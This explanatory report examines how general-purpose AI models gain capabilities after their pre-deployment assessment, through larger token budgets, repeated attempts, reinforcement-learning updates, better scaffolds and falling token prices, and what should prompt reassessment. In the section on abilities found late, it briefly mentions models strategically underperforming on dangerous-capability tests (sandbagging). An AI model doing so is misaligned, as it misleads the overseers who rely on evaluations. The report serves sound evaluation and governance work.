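# How AI models gain capabilities after their pre-deployment assessment, and when they should be assessed again

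## What is assessed before release and what can change afterwards

Before a company releases a general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, it usually tests whether the model could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. These tests and the accompanying risk analysis are called the pre-deployment assessment, and the company uses the result to decide whether to release the model and with what restrictions. Many company policies and several laws rely heavily on this one assessment, but models can become more capable after release, in some cases without any further training. According to Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, relying on the pre-deployment assessment assumes that a model's abilities depend mainly on the computing power and data used to train it. Under that assumption, an assessment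 at the end of training would hold for as long as the model stayed in use.

### From training run to release

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them. Training sets the weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts the next token (a word or word fragment) in an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. The largest training runs often need tens of thousands of chips.

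Post-training comes next. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the weights towards the attempts that scored well. Claude Mythos 5.1, which the AI company Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, went through both stages. Its safety document, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), reports that the company saved copies of the weights along the way, called snapshots (other developers say checkpoints), and tested several. Anthropic based its final judgement on the release candidate and on the trend across earlier snapshots. The finished model tended to refuse on some biology tests, which would have made it look less able than it was. Anthropic therefore took several scores from an earlier snapshot that had not been trained to decline harmful requests, rather than from the weights that customers received.

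Outside testers work under tight limits. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. It relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and ran three tests of its own. According to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, SecureBio gained access to OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026, sent first findings on 30 October, received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. With OpenAI's outer filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request, so the model changed during the assessment.

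A publicly released AI system consists of weights and safeguards. Anthropic sells the same weights under two names, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.1, while everyone else gets Fable 5.1, which has extra filters to catch risky biology and cybersecurity requests. On most interfaces, an older model answers the cybersecurity requests that the filters flag, so Fable performs about as well as the older model on such tasks. If Anthropic loosened the filters, the public would gain abilities that the weights already had.

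Developers release new versions within months. Anthropic published the safety document for version 5 of this line in June 2026. Version 5.2 appeared on 9 November, ten weeks after 5.1, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents it as an upgrade with better coding, reasoning and vision. OpenAI documented later versions in three ways within six weeks. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a separate safety document for an October update of two models that kept their names. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra as a supplement to an earlier model's assessment, and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is a full document with a change log. Customers and officials cannot tell from a version number how much retraining a model has had.

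### What a test result describes

To test a model, the tester has to decide how to run its weights. Running a trained model takes computing power, called inference compute. The tester sets a token budget, which is the most text the model may read and write while working on a task. The tester also chooses a scaffold (or harness), the software around the model that supplies instructions, memory, tools such as a web browser, or extra copies of the model to share the work. Elicitation is the effort that goes into bringing out the most a model can do. A score depends on the weights, budget, scaffold and elicitation together.

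Adding a message during a test can raise a model's score without any change to its weights. ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model can earn up to 16 points, called flags, on each one by getting closer to a working attack. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with a limit of 300 turns per attempt, and the model averaged 11.80 flags. In another set of runs with the same weights and turn limit, the harness inserted a message urging the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early without a full exploit, and the average rose by about 7%, to 12.61. Anthropic ran both versions with all safeguards off and used ExploitBench's own harness instead of one designed for Anthropic's models. It cautions that the scores may not be comparable with public leaderboards.

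McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that a model may fail a task simply because it ran out of tokens. Published results on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, typically come from tests that allow about 64,000 tokens per question. Their study, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, allowed five million. Instead of a single score, they recommend publishing a capability curve, which plots a model's score against the inference compute it was allowed. A curve that levels off doesn't necessarily show the limit of the model's ability, because turn limits, timeouts and poor handling of long transcripts can also flatten it.

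How much elicitation is enough depends on who might misuse the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's safety framework, which lists fine-tuning, better prompts, several copies of the model working together, and whatever tools help most. Under the framework, testers should match the resources of the people likely to misuse the model. The reviewers gave that passage 75% because the company had not specified those resources.

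*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's capability result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone else may get more out of it by trying harder or spending more. A developer who cannot put an upper limit on what others will get out of a model has a reason to restrict who may use it.

### Three ways to gain after release

Users can use more inference compute on the same weights by raising the token budget, letting the model work for hours instead of minutes, or running many attempts and keeping the best one. Goemans and colleagues call the resulting improvement inference gain. It requires no new software and becomes cheaper over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that computation per dollar on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years.

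Further training changes a model's weights. The developer may update the model with reinforcement learning, or a customer may fine-tune it if the developer offers that service or has published the weights. AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. McFadyen and colleagues note that the newer checkpoint was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack. Both checkpoints had the same name, but nobody could have safely inferred the newer one's abilities from the older one's results.

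A better scaffold, or harness, can also raise a model's performance without any change to its weights. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions two harnesses: OpenAI's own Codex, which the company had updated to speed up computer use, and the harness of Devin, an outside company's coding agent. Test results from one harness may not hold for the other, and a developer cannot test a model in a harness that nobody has written yet. Once someone publishes a successful design, others can copy it easily.

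Goemans and colleagues use slightly different categories. Their term "systems gain" covers scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. This report counts fine-tuning as changed weights, because it produces a new set of numbers that a tester can compare with the old one. Goemans and colleagues also include "asset gain", the improvement from combining a model with things its developer never had, such as classified data or a government's specialised equipment.

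One objection is that the underlying model still sets the limits. Many of the best-known successes of scaffolding used models at or near the frontier, which suggests that regulators are right to watch the strongest new models. Goemans and colleagues accept much of this, and want to supplement model-level rules, not replace them. They reply that even if the best models alone determine the upper limit, cheap improvements let more actors reach a dangerous level below it. That reply is sound, but its importance depends on how big the improvements are.

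### A new ability or one found late

Suppose that six months after release, an outside group gets a model to carry out an attack that the developer's assessment had concluded it could not. The group may have used a larger budget, retrained weights or a better scaffold. Or the model may already have been able to do it at release, under much the same conditions, and the testers missed it because they wrote poor prompts or ended their attempts too early. Models can also underperform strategically on tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues use the term "elicitation failure" for a developer's inability to bring out abilities that its model can show in later use.

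Even a developer with full access can struggle to interpret a low score. On CoBench, an internal test of diagnosing real engineering problems, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, an earlier Anthropic model, although staff found Mythos somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests the result may be an artefact of the test, possibly because Mythos tends to run shorter investigations on the same token budget, but doubts that this affected the absolute score much.

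The boundary between a late discovery and a new gain is also blurry. Anyone willing to pay could have bought a larger token budget on release day, so an ability that appears only at that budget was in some sense there from the start. A more workable standard, which Goemans and colleagues see developers adopting, is what a person with given resources could get the model to do in a given time. Testers should have found any ability within that range at release, while an ability that depends on a scaffold nobody had yet built, or on a price nobody could yet get, is a later gain. The distinction matters because missed abilities call for more thorough testing before release, while later gains call for another assessment afterwards.

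Controlled comparisons can, in principle, separate the four explanations. Repeating the original test is a poor first step because it can detect only changes in the weights.

| Explanation | Original test, repeated on the current weights | Comparison that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| More inference compute | Same score, apart from chance | Original scaffold with small and large budgets |
| Changed weights | Score may change | Old and new weights in one configuration |
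| Better scaffold | Same score, apart from chance | Old and new scaffolds on one budget |
| Ability missed at assessment | Same score, apart from chance | More effort, using only methods and resources available at release |

To make these comparisons, a regulator would need the old weights, the original test software, a record of every setting and the money to rerun the tests. The old weights usually sit on the developer's servers, and published accounts often leave out the settings. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) checked academic papers that evaluated reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering. Only 21.2% of the full texts disclosed whether the researchers had switched reasoning on. Some company safety documents are far more detailed, but an official who turns to the research literature for an independent view will often find a score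 without the settings that produced it. Several causes may also act at once, as when a developer releases new weights and a new harness on the same day.

### Why laws count training compute

Lawmakers needed a way to identify the few models that deserved close attention, ideally before they were built, and training compute suited the purpose. Heim and Koessler set out the case in 2024. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of data. It is a single number that is easy to calculate, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing the model. It also tracks cost, since at the prices Heim and Koessler used, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. A compute threshold, the amount above which extra duties apply, would therefore mostly spare small firms and university groups.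 Above all, compute tracked capability. Researchers had found regular patterns, known as scaling laws, in how a model's prediction error falls as training compute grows, and lower error tended to bring better performance on practical tasks. A developer who cut compute to stay under a threshold would thus end up with a weaker model if its methods stayed the same.

Heim and Koessler meant the compute threshold only as a first filter. Compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imprecise, so they wanted tests of the model itself to determine which safeguards it needed. They advised counting pre-training compute alone, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. They also recommended periodically repeating capability tests on enhanced versions of the model, and warned that pre-training might one day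 matter less.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, wrote with Google DeepMind staff that pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. They wrote that the link between compute and capability has weakened since then, as developers have come to rely on other kinds of training and on tools. They still expect the most capable models to come from the biggest spenders, so a compute threshold keeps some value as a filter. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, adds that a shift of computing power from pre-training to use could undermine rules that depend on such thresholds. A bigger token budget or a better scaffold can make a model more capable without adding to its training compute.

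This raises the measurement question of how much capability models gain after their pre-deployment assessment, and the policy question of what should prompt another assessment.

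## More computing power at the time of use

The easiest way to increase a released model's capabilities is to let it work longer or make more attempts, and doing so doesn't prompt the developer to test the model again. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that models can solve substantially harder reasoning problems with more inference compute. But the gain varies widely between tasks and often depends on whether anyone can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

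In a note on metrics of model ability, METR (2026) argues that a single score at a reasonable budget is enough if a model's capability curve flattens early, but that the measure has to take spending into account if the curve keeps rising.

### One long attempt or many short ones

Serial scaling puts the extra compute into a single attempt. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each new token depends on the ones before it. More tokens let the model split a problem into parts, detect a mistake and try another approach. An agent, which is a model that acts through tools in a loop, works in a similar way over a longer stretch, running a command, reading the output and choosing the next command. If a simulated break-in takes two hundred steps, an agent that must stop after fifty will fail even if it got all fifty right.

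Long runs eventually fill the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. In context compaction, the model summarizes its earlier work when the transcript grows too long, and the software replaces the old text with the summary so the run can continue. The summary leaves things out, so the agent may lose a detail it needs later.

Parallel scaling spreads the compute over separate attempts and then selects one result. The selector may be an automatic test, a majority vote, another model that grades the answers, or a person. Because the attempts can run at the same time, a hundred can take no longer than one.

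Many short attempts can succeed where a single long one has stalled. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a METR researcher who posts as joelbkr gives an example from RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended research problems in machine learning. METR's staff expected the models' early gains on it to level off. A single attempt typically did level off over time, but the best result kept improving as the number of attempts grew. On most of these problems the agent can see its own score as it works, so a simple program could run attempts one after another and keep the best.

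### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 2%, ten attempts give about an 18% chance of success, 50 give about 64% and 100 give about 87%. A tester who makes five attempts, a common number in published evaluations, has a 90% chance of seeing no success and may record the task as beyond the model, even though someone who can pay for 100 attempts will probably succeed.

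METR describes a measure called cost-of-pass, which is the expected cost of one success. It equals the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that the attempt succeeds. If an attempt costs $10 and works 2% of the time, the cost-of-pass is $500.

Real attempts are not independent, because they come from the same weights. A model that lacks a necessary fact, or misreads the task in the same way each time, will keep failing however many times it tries. An average success rate can hide this. If a model has a 4% chance per attempt on half of a benchmark's tasks and no chance on the rest, its average is 2%. Fifty attempts per task would then solve about 43% of the benchmark, compared with 64% if every task had a 2% chance, and no number of attempts would solve more than half. Returns also diminish where repetition does work. According to research that METR quotes, AlphaCode, an older programming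 system, went from almost 0% on a single try to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

The formula also counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, but a successful attempt is useful only to someone who can identify it. An attacker can usually tell that an exploit works because it gets them in, whereas a user with a hundred different answers to a chemistry question still has to check them. A 2024 paper by Brown and colleagues, which METR quotes on this limit, found that the share of problems solved by at least one sample kept growing as the number of samples rose ten-thousandfold. In fields without an automatic checker, however, majority votes and grading models stopped improving the chosen answer after several hundred samples. Failed attempts can also make success less likely, for example by alerting the people who defend a network.

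### Twelve models on seven benchmarks

The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 study measured both kinds of scaling under controlled conditions. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench, which sets tasks on a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, which asks for changes to real software projects
- FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems
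- HealthBench, which grades answers in medical conversations against doctors' criteria
- Humanity's Last Exam, without its multiple-choice questions, which a model could solve by guessing repeatedly

They added AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity tests. The first, with results for ten models, is a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to find a hidden string by breaking into a system. The second, with results for five models, is The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. These results bring the total number of models to twelve.

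On the five main benchmarks, every model used the same plain scaffold, which gave it three ways to use more compute. Each attempt had a budget of 5 million to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. The scaffold compacted the running text whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. The model could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the attempt ended if a second model judged three or more consecutive answers equivalent. Each model made five attempts per task with feedback on whether its answers were correct, and five without. The cyber tests used a similar set-up with feedback and larger budgets of 50 million tokens for the capture-the-flag tasks and up to 100 million for The Last Ones.

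The table gives the average improvement when McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from the usual published level to their own. Where published budgets vary, the starting point is the top of the range.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain with feedback (points) | Gain without feedback (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.2 | 1.3 |
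| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 15.5 | 8.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The gains in software engineering are small partly because the usual token budgets are already large. *More compute, more capability*, AISI's post accompanying the study, starts from a budget of 1 million tokens and reports that increasing it to 10 million raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Both results can be true because most of the improvement came at budgets smaller than those in the table. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it rests on only twelve problems, each worth more than eight percentage points, and because the gain varied widely between models.

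On several benchmarks, models were still improving when the token budget ran out, so these data don't show where their scores would level off. McFadyen and colleagues count a model as still improving if its score rises by at least one percentage point for a tenfold increase in tokens. By that measure, all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, as were all six on TerminalBench at 10 million and three of the five on The Last Ones.

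Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. They solved harder tasks and did so more reliably, though the number of tokens they needed per task fell less consistently. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early as the budget grew, while the later ones generally kept improving. A budget that was ample for last year's model may therefore cut off this year's while it is still improving, and a developer that keeps its test settings fixed to compare models will tend to underestimate its newest model the most.

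McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten shorter attempts that shared the same total budget. Splitting the budget raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. It added about six points on TerminalBench and about three on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, where each attempt needs many steps to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, the three newest did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, so a tester who only repeats short runs could miss what the strongest models can do.

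The method may exaggerate the gains. McFadyen and colleagues estimated the score at 1 million tokens from how far a much longer run had got by that point. METR warns that this matches a separate run with a smaller budget only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later. An agent told it has little time may skip checks and submit sooner. Its true low-budget score would then be higher, and the gain from extra compute smaller.

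Using more tokens eventually brings smaller gains, at least on tests made up of questions. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) groups public benchmark results by the half-year in which each model came out. In every period, performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens, although that number has grown on most benchmarks. The comparison over time uses tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and competition mathematics. These tests need far fewer steps than a simulated cyberattack, so the results are weak evidence about the limits on long agent tasks.

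### Whether feedback flatters the results

In half the runs on the main benchmarks, the software told the model whether each answer was right. Real users often don't have this feedback. If the gains came mainly from it, a customer or an attacker without it would see smaller gains than those measured on the benchmarks.

On Humanity's Last Exam, being able to submit again raised the success rate by 25 points with feedback and 9 points without it. A model that learns its answer is wrong can rule it out and try another, and a typical run on this benchmark kept improving for a dozen submissions. On SWE-Bench Pro, feedback made a smaller but still statistically significant difference, with gains of 16 points with it and 13 without. McFadyen and colleagues found that feedback had no significant effect on success on the other three benchmarks.

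The scoring software also helped the runs without feedback by giving credit if any submission was correct. A person without the answer key would have to pick one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, because models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. They didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

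Grading errors can also inflate the results. A second language model marked the answers on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, and every extra attempt gives it another chance to accept a wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, it wrongly accepted about 0.05% of incorrect answers. If these errors were independent, the formula for repeated attempts would give a false success in 0.5% of cases with ten attempts and 4.9% with a hundred. The real effect is smaller because most grading disagreements involved the same few questions, and it cannot account for a 19-point gain.

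The HealthBench result is more doubtful. On answers where two stronger graders agreed with each other, the study's grader scored more than 0.2 too high (out of 1) about 17% of the time and more than 0.2 too low about 18% of the time. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out over many submissions. They do in an average, but they may not when a test counts the best of ten attempts, because one overestimate can turn a failure into a success, while an underestimate does no damage if another attempt passes. Some of the 28-point gain from splitting the budget on HealthBench may therefore come from grading errors.

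The results with feedback are more relevant to some kinds of misuse than others. Cyber attackers can run their code and see whether it works, so a realistic cyber test includes feedback. Someone following a model's advice on growing a pathogen might wait days for a result that is hard to interpret. AISI suggests that extra compute may help less where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. The lower figures without feedback are the better guide for those tasks.

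### Longer tasks, larger budgets

Cybersecurity offers the clearest evidence that testing models with a small token budget underestimates their ability. Around 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks required budgets of 10 million tokens or more for the models to solve them, and some required up to 50 million. AISI also uses success rates to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14, with no change to the models' weights.

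The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. Using 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which makes the doubling time more than a third shorter. An official who plans the next round of assessments around the slower trend would schedule them too late.

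Part of the explanation is that long tasks take more work. For each of 289 cyber and software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week-long task took billions. The Last Ones would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

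The essay *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates the extra compute that larger tasks need from inference scaling in a narrower sense. Its author expects cost to grow in proportion to the work up to some length of task. Beyond that length, a model is near the limit of its ability, and each further gain takes more compute than the last. The distinction affects how to interpret a failed test. If the agent was making steady progress when its tokens ran out, a moderately larger budget may be enough for it to succeed. An agent that had been stuck for the last million tokens is much less worrying, although a fresh attempt might still succeed.

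On HealthBench, all six models reached a real plateau within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens, and several hundred times as many tokens added almost nothing. AISI attributes this to how little an agent can check in a medical conversation, since extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. McFadyen and colleagues are more cautious, saying that the models may have lacked the necessary knowledge, the grader may have been unable to detect further improvement, or the scaffold may have been a poor fit for the task.

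### What a long run costs

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* builds on earlier work in which AISI and the firm Irregular each tested models from November 2025 and earlier on their own private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both found that recent models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than was typical, while older models gained less.

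An AISI run with the 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 on easy challenges to as much as $20 on medium and most hard ones, and approached $100 on a few of the hardest. Testing becomes expensive because runs are repeated. At $10 a run, ten attempts at each of a hundred tasks cost $10,000, and a tester may need to do this for several versions of a model. An attacker interested in only one target can spend the whole budget on it. Fifty attempts at a task with a 2% success rate would cost about $500 and give a 64% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent.

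Increasing the token budget for each run is worthwhile only up to a point. In AISI's tests, every doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each equal gain took twice as many extra tokens as the one before. Irregular proposed tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. This figure is very high at small budgets, where almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong. Testers can use the lowest point to estimate roughly what a sensible attacker would spend per attempt. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to establish true success rates precisely, so the curves could shift with more data.

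Outsiders usually can't compare an attacker's budget with the one used in testing. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources that described test set-ups for the benchmarks in their study, and 42 did not give a token budget. Proposals to test at several budgets would help with this comparison only if developers also published the budgets.

### Cheaper tokens for an unchanged model

A developer's test report records what a model did with a certain number of tokens. Users budget in money, and the price of tokens can fall after release. The gap between the number of tokens tested and the number users can afford then widens, even though the model hasn't changed.

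For example, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and inexpensive model, on 26 June 2026 at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). On 30 July, OpenAI cut both prices by 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20 (OpenAI, 2026, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*). The same money then bought five times as many tokens from a model that had been on general sale for only about three weeks.

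To see what a larger fall in price could do, suppose a developer tests a model with 2 million tokens per attempt, at an average price of $1 per million, and finds that it succeeds at 5% of a set of cyber tasks. Each attempt costs $2. If the price falls to 10 cents within a year, $2 will buy 20 million tokens, ten times the assessed budget. The effect on the score can be estimated from an AISI illustration, in which a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. If every doubling of the token budget adds the same amount, the gain is about 5.4 percentage points per doubling.

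| Price after a year | Tokens for $2 | Estimated success rate | Comparable change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 2 million | 5% | GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship, on 30 July |
| $0.50 | 4 million | 10% | Indexes of average token prices |
| $0.20 | 10 million | 17–18% | GPT-5.6 Luna on 30 July |
| $0.10 | 20 million | 23% | None for an unchanged model in these examples |

The money could also pay for repeated attempts. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt, five attempts give it about a 10% chance of solving it at least once. After a tenfold fall in price, the same sum would pay for 50 attempts, raising the chance to 64%.

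The tenfold figure is the upper end of the better current estimates. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks, which accounts for how many tokens each model uses. The price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives very roughly the same range. In one of its examples, the cost of reaching about 27% on FrontierMath fell threefold in eight months. If costs kept falling tenfold a year, a task that cost $50,000 when AI first managed it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

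Some estimates are much higher. Epoch AI earlier estimated a 9- to 900-fold decline per year, depending on the performance level, but has since said that this analysis did not account for reasoning models, which use more tokens. Ruiloba Portilla calculates a median 73-fold decline per year in the cost of running a composite of several benchmarks. Averaging the same data differently gives a 32,000-fold decline, or 27-fold if one performance level is left out. These estimates are too unstable to be a good basis for deciding when to test a model again.

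Even the lower estimates need care, because they track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Much of the fall in that price comes from new, smaller models that match older, larger ones. A new model should have its own assessment, so the old model's assessment becomes out of date only if the price of the old model itself falls. There is less evidence of such falls. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) finds that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. At those rates, a tenfold fall takes about three and a half to five years. Prices for flagship models, which are the most likely to have dangerous abilities, show no clear decline. Better hardware alone would take about seven years to produce a tenfold fall, at the rate Heim and Koessler cite.

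Average token prices fell quickly in 2026. Phillips (2026) reports in *The AI boom has a new complication* that one price index had dropped 54% between late May and October, and a second index had dropped 48% since late February. A dollar therefore bought about twice as many tokens. Some of that drop came from customers who moved to cheaper models, and some from long agent runs that reuse stored text at a discount, so the drop overstates how much cheaper any one model became.

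Prices can also stop falling. OpenAI credits its price cuts to greater efficiency, but the two savings it quantifies, a 20% lower cost of running Sol and over 15% more efficient token generation, are far smaller than the 80% cut on Luna. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to pressure from cheaper Chinese models whose weights are public. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that by late November, rental prices for AI chips had risen during the year while token prices plunged. Companies cannot keep cutting token prices indefinitely if chips keep getting more expensive.

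A developer that sells access to its model can track its own prices and retire an old model before tokens become cheap enough for users to far exceed the budget used in testing. It cannot retire weights that it has published, because anyone with a copy can keep running them on whatever hardware becomes available.

The price may hardly matter to well-funded attackers. A 50-million-token run cost around $10, so on the day of release they could already have paid for far more computing power than most testers allow. Falling prices matter more to people with little money.

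## Further training after release

Unlike a bigger token budget, further training changes a model's weights after the developer has assessed them. Customers may notice only a small change in the model's version number, or nothing at all. Because the developer starts from the existing model and pays only for the added training, it can release updates far more often than it could train new models from scratch.

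### How a reinforcement-learning update works

The developer starts from a saved copy of the weights and a large collection of tasks that software can score. A typical coding task is a real project with a bug, plus tests that a correct fix will pass. A mathematics task may need only a known answer. For agent tasks, the developer also builds an environment, a sealed-off computer with the files and tools the model needs.

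The model attempts each task several times, and the attempts differ because it picks each token partly at random. A program scores each attempt when it ends. In *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (2026), Baronio, Pan and colleagues at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, describe software tasks on which one attempt often takes tens or hundreds of turns.

The training software then compares the scores. Suppose the model attempts a task eight times and passes twice. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.25, so each success beats the average by 0.75 and each failure falls short by 0.25. In one common method, the software changes the weights in proportion to

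Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log P(attempt i)

Here rᵢ is the score of attempt i, r̄ is the average score, and the last term is the direction of change that would make attempt i more likely. The update makes the choices in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. The model tries again with the new weights, and the cycle repeats many times. The developer then picks a checkpoint, tests it and releases it.

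If all eight attempts fail, every difference in the formula is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The method therefore needs tasks that the model already solves occasionally. A tester who made a hundred attempts before release might have seen some of those rare successes and known which tasks an update could make the model solve reliably. But this testing would not reveal every capability the model could gain, because a developer can train it on easier tasks until it begins to succeed at harder ones it had never solved.

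### What an update costs

Before reasoning models, developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch's illustrative figures for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 are about $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training. Around September 2024, new methods made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. With those figures, an extra $4 million of post-training would then have improved the model at least as much as an extra $400 million of pre-training.

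Epoch also estimates that the new methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. It calls this a rough figure that is based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

Scaling up post-training improved models so much for so little extra compute because it started out using very little. Reinforcement learning otherwise uses compute inefficiently, as the title of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* suggests. A pass or fail at the end of an attempt carries at most one bit of information, even if the attempt ran to tens of thousands of tokens, whereas in pre-training the model gets a correction at every token.

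The chips also spend much of their time generating attempts, which uses them less fully than pre-training does. Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* assumes that chips run at 5–20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15–35% in pre-training. At the midpoints of those ranges, each operation takes about twice as much chip time in reinforcement learning. An update can therefore cost a developer more than its operation count implies.

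Large updates need a lot of hardware. Cognition trained its coding model SWE-1.6 on thousands of Nvidia's GB200 chips. But better engineering is making training faster. Baronio and colleagues report that their training steps ran six times faster than three months earlier, partly because they used less precise arithmetic to generate the model's attempts.

### The growing share of post-training

Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. The table applies that pace to a model whose post-training starts at 1% of its pre-training, assuming pre-training stays fixed.

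| Time | Post-training compute (pre-training = 1) | Post-training's share of the total | Total compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.01 | 1% | 1 |
| 4 months | 0.1 | 9% | 1.1 |
| 8 months | 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 12 months | 10 | 91% | 11 |

In the first eight months, post-training compute grows a hundredfold while total training compute only doubles, so an official who watches the total would see little of this growth. The next tenfold increase in post-training takes 4.5 times as much compute as all the training before it, and the one after that takes about eight times as much as all the training before it. Epoch therefore wrote in September 2025 that the pace could not last much more than a year. GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more than either.

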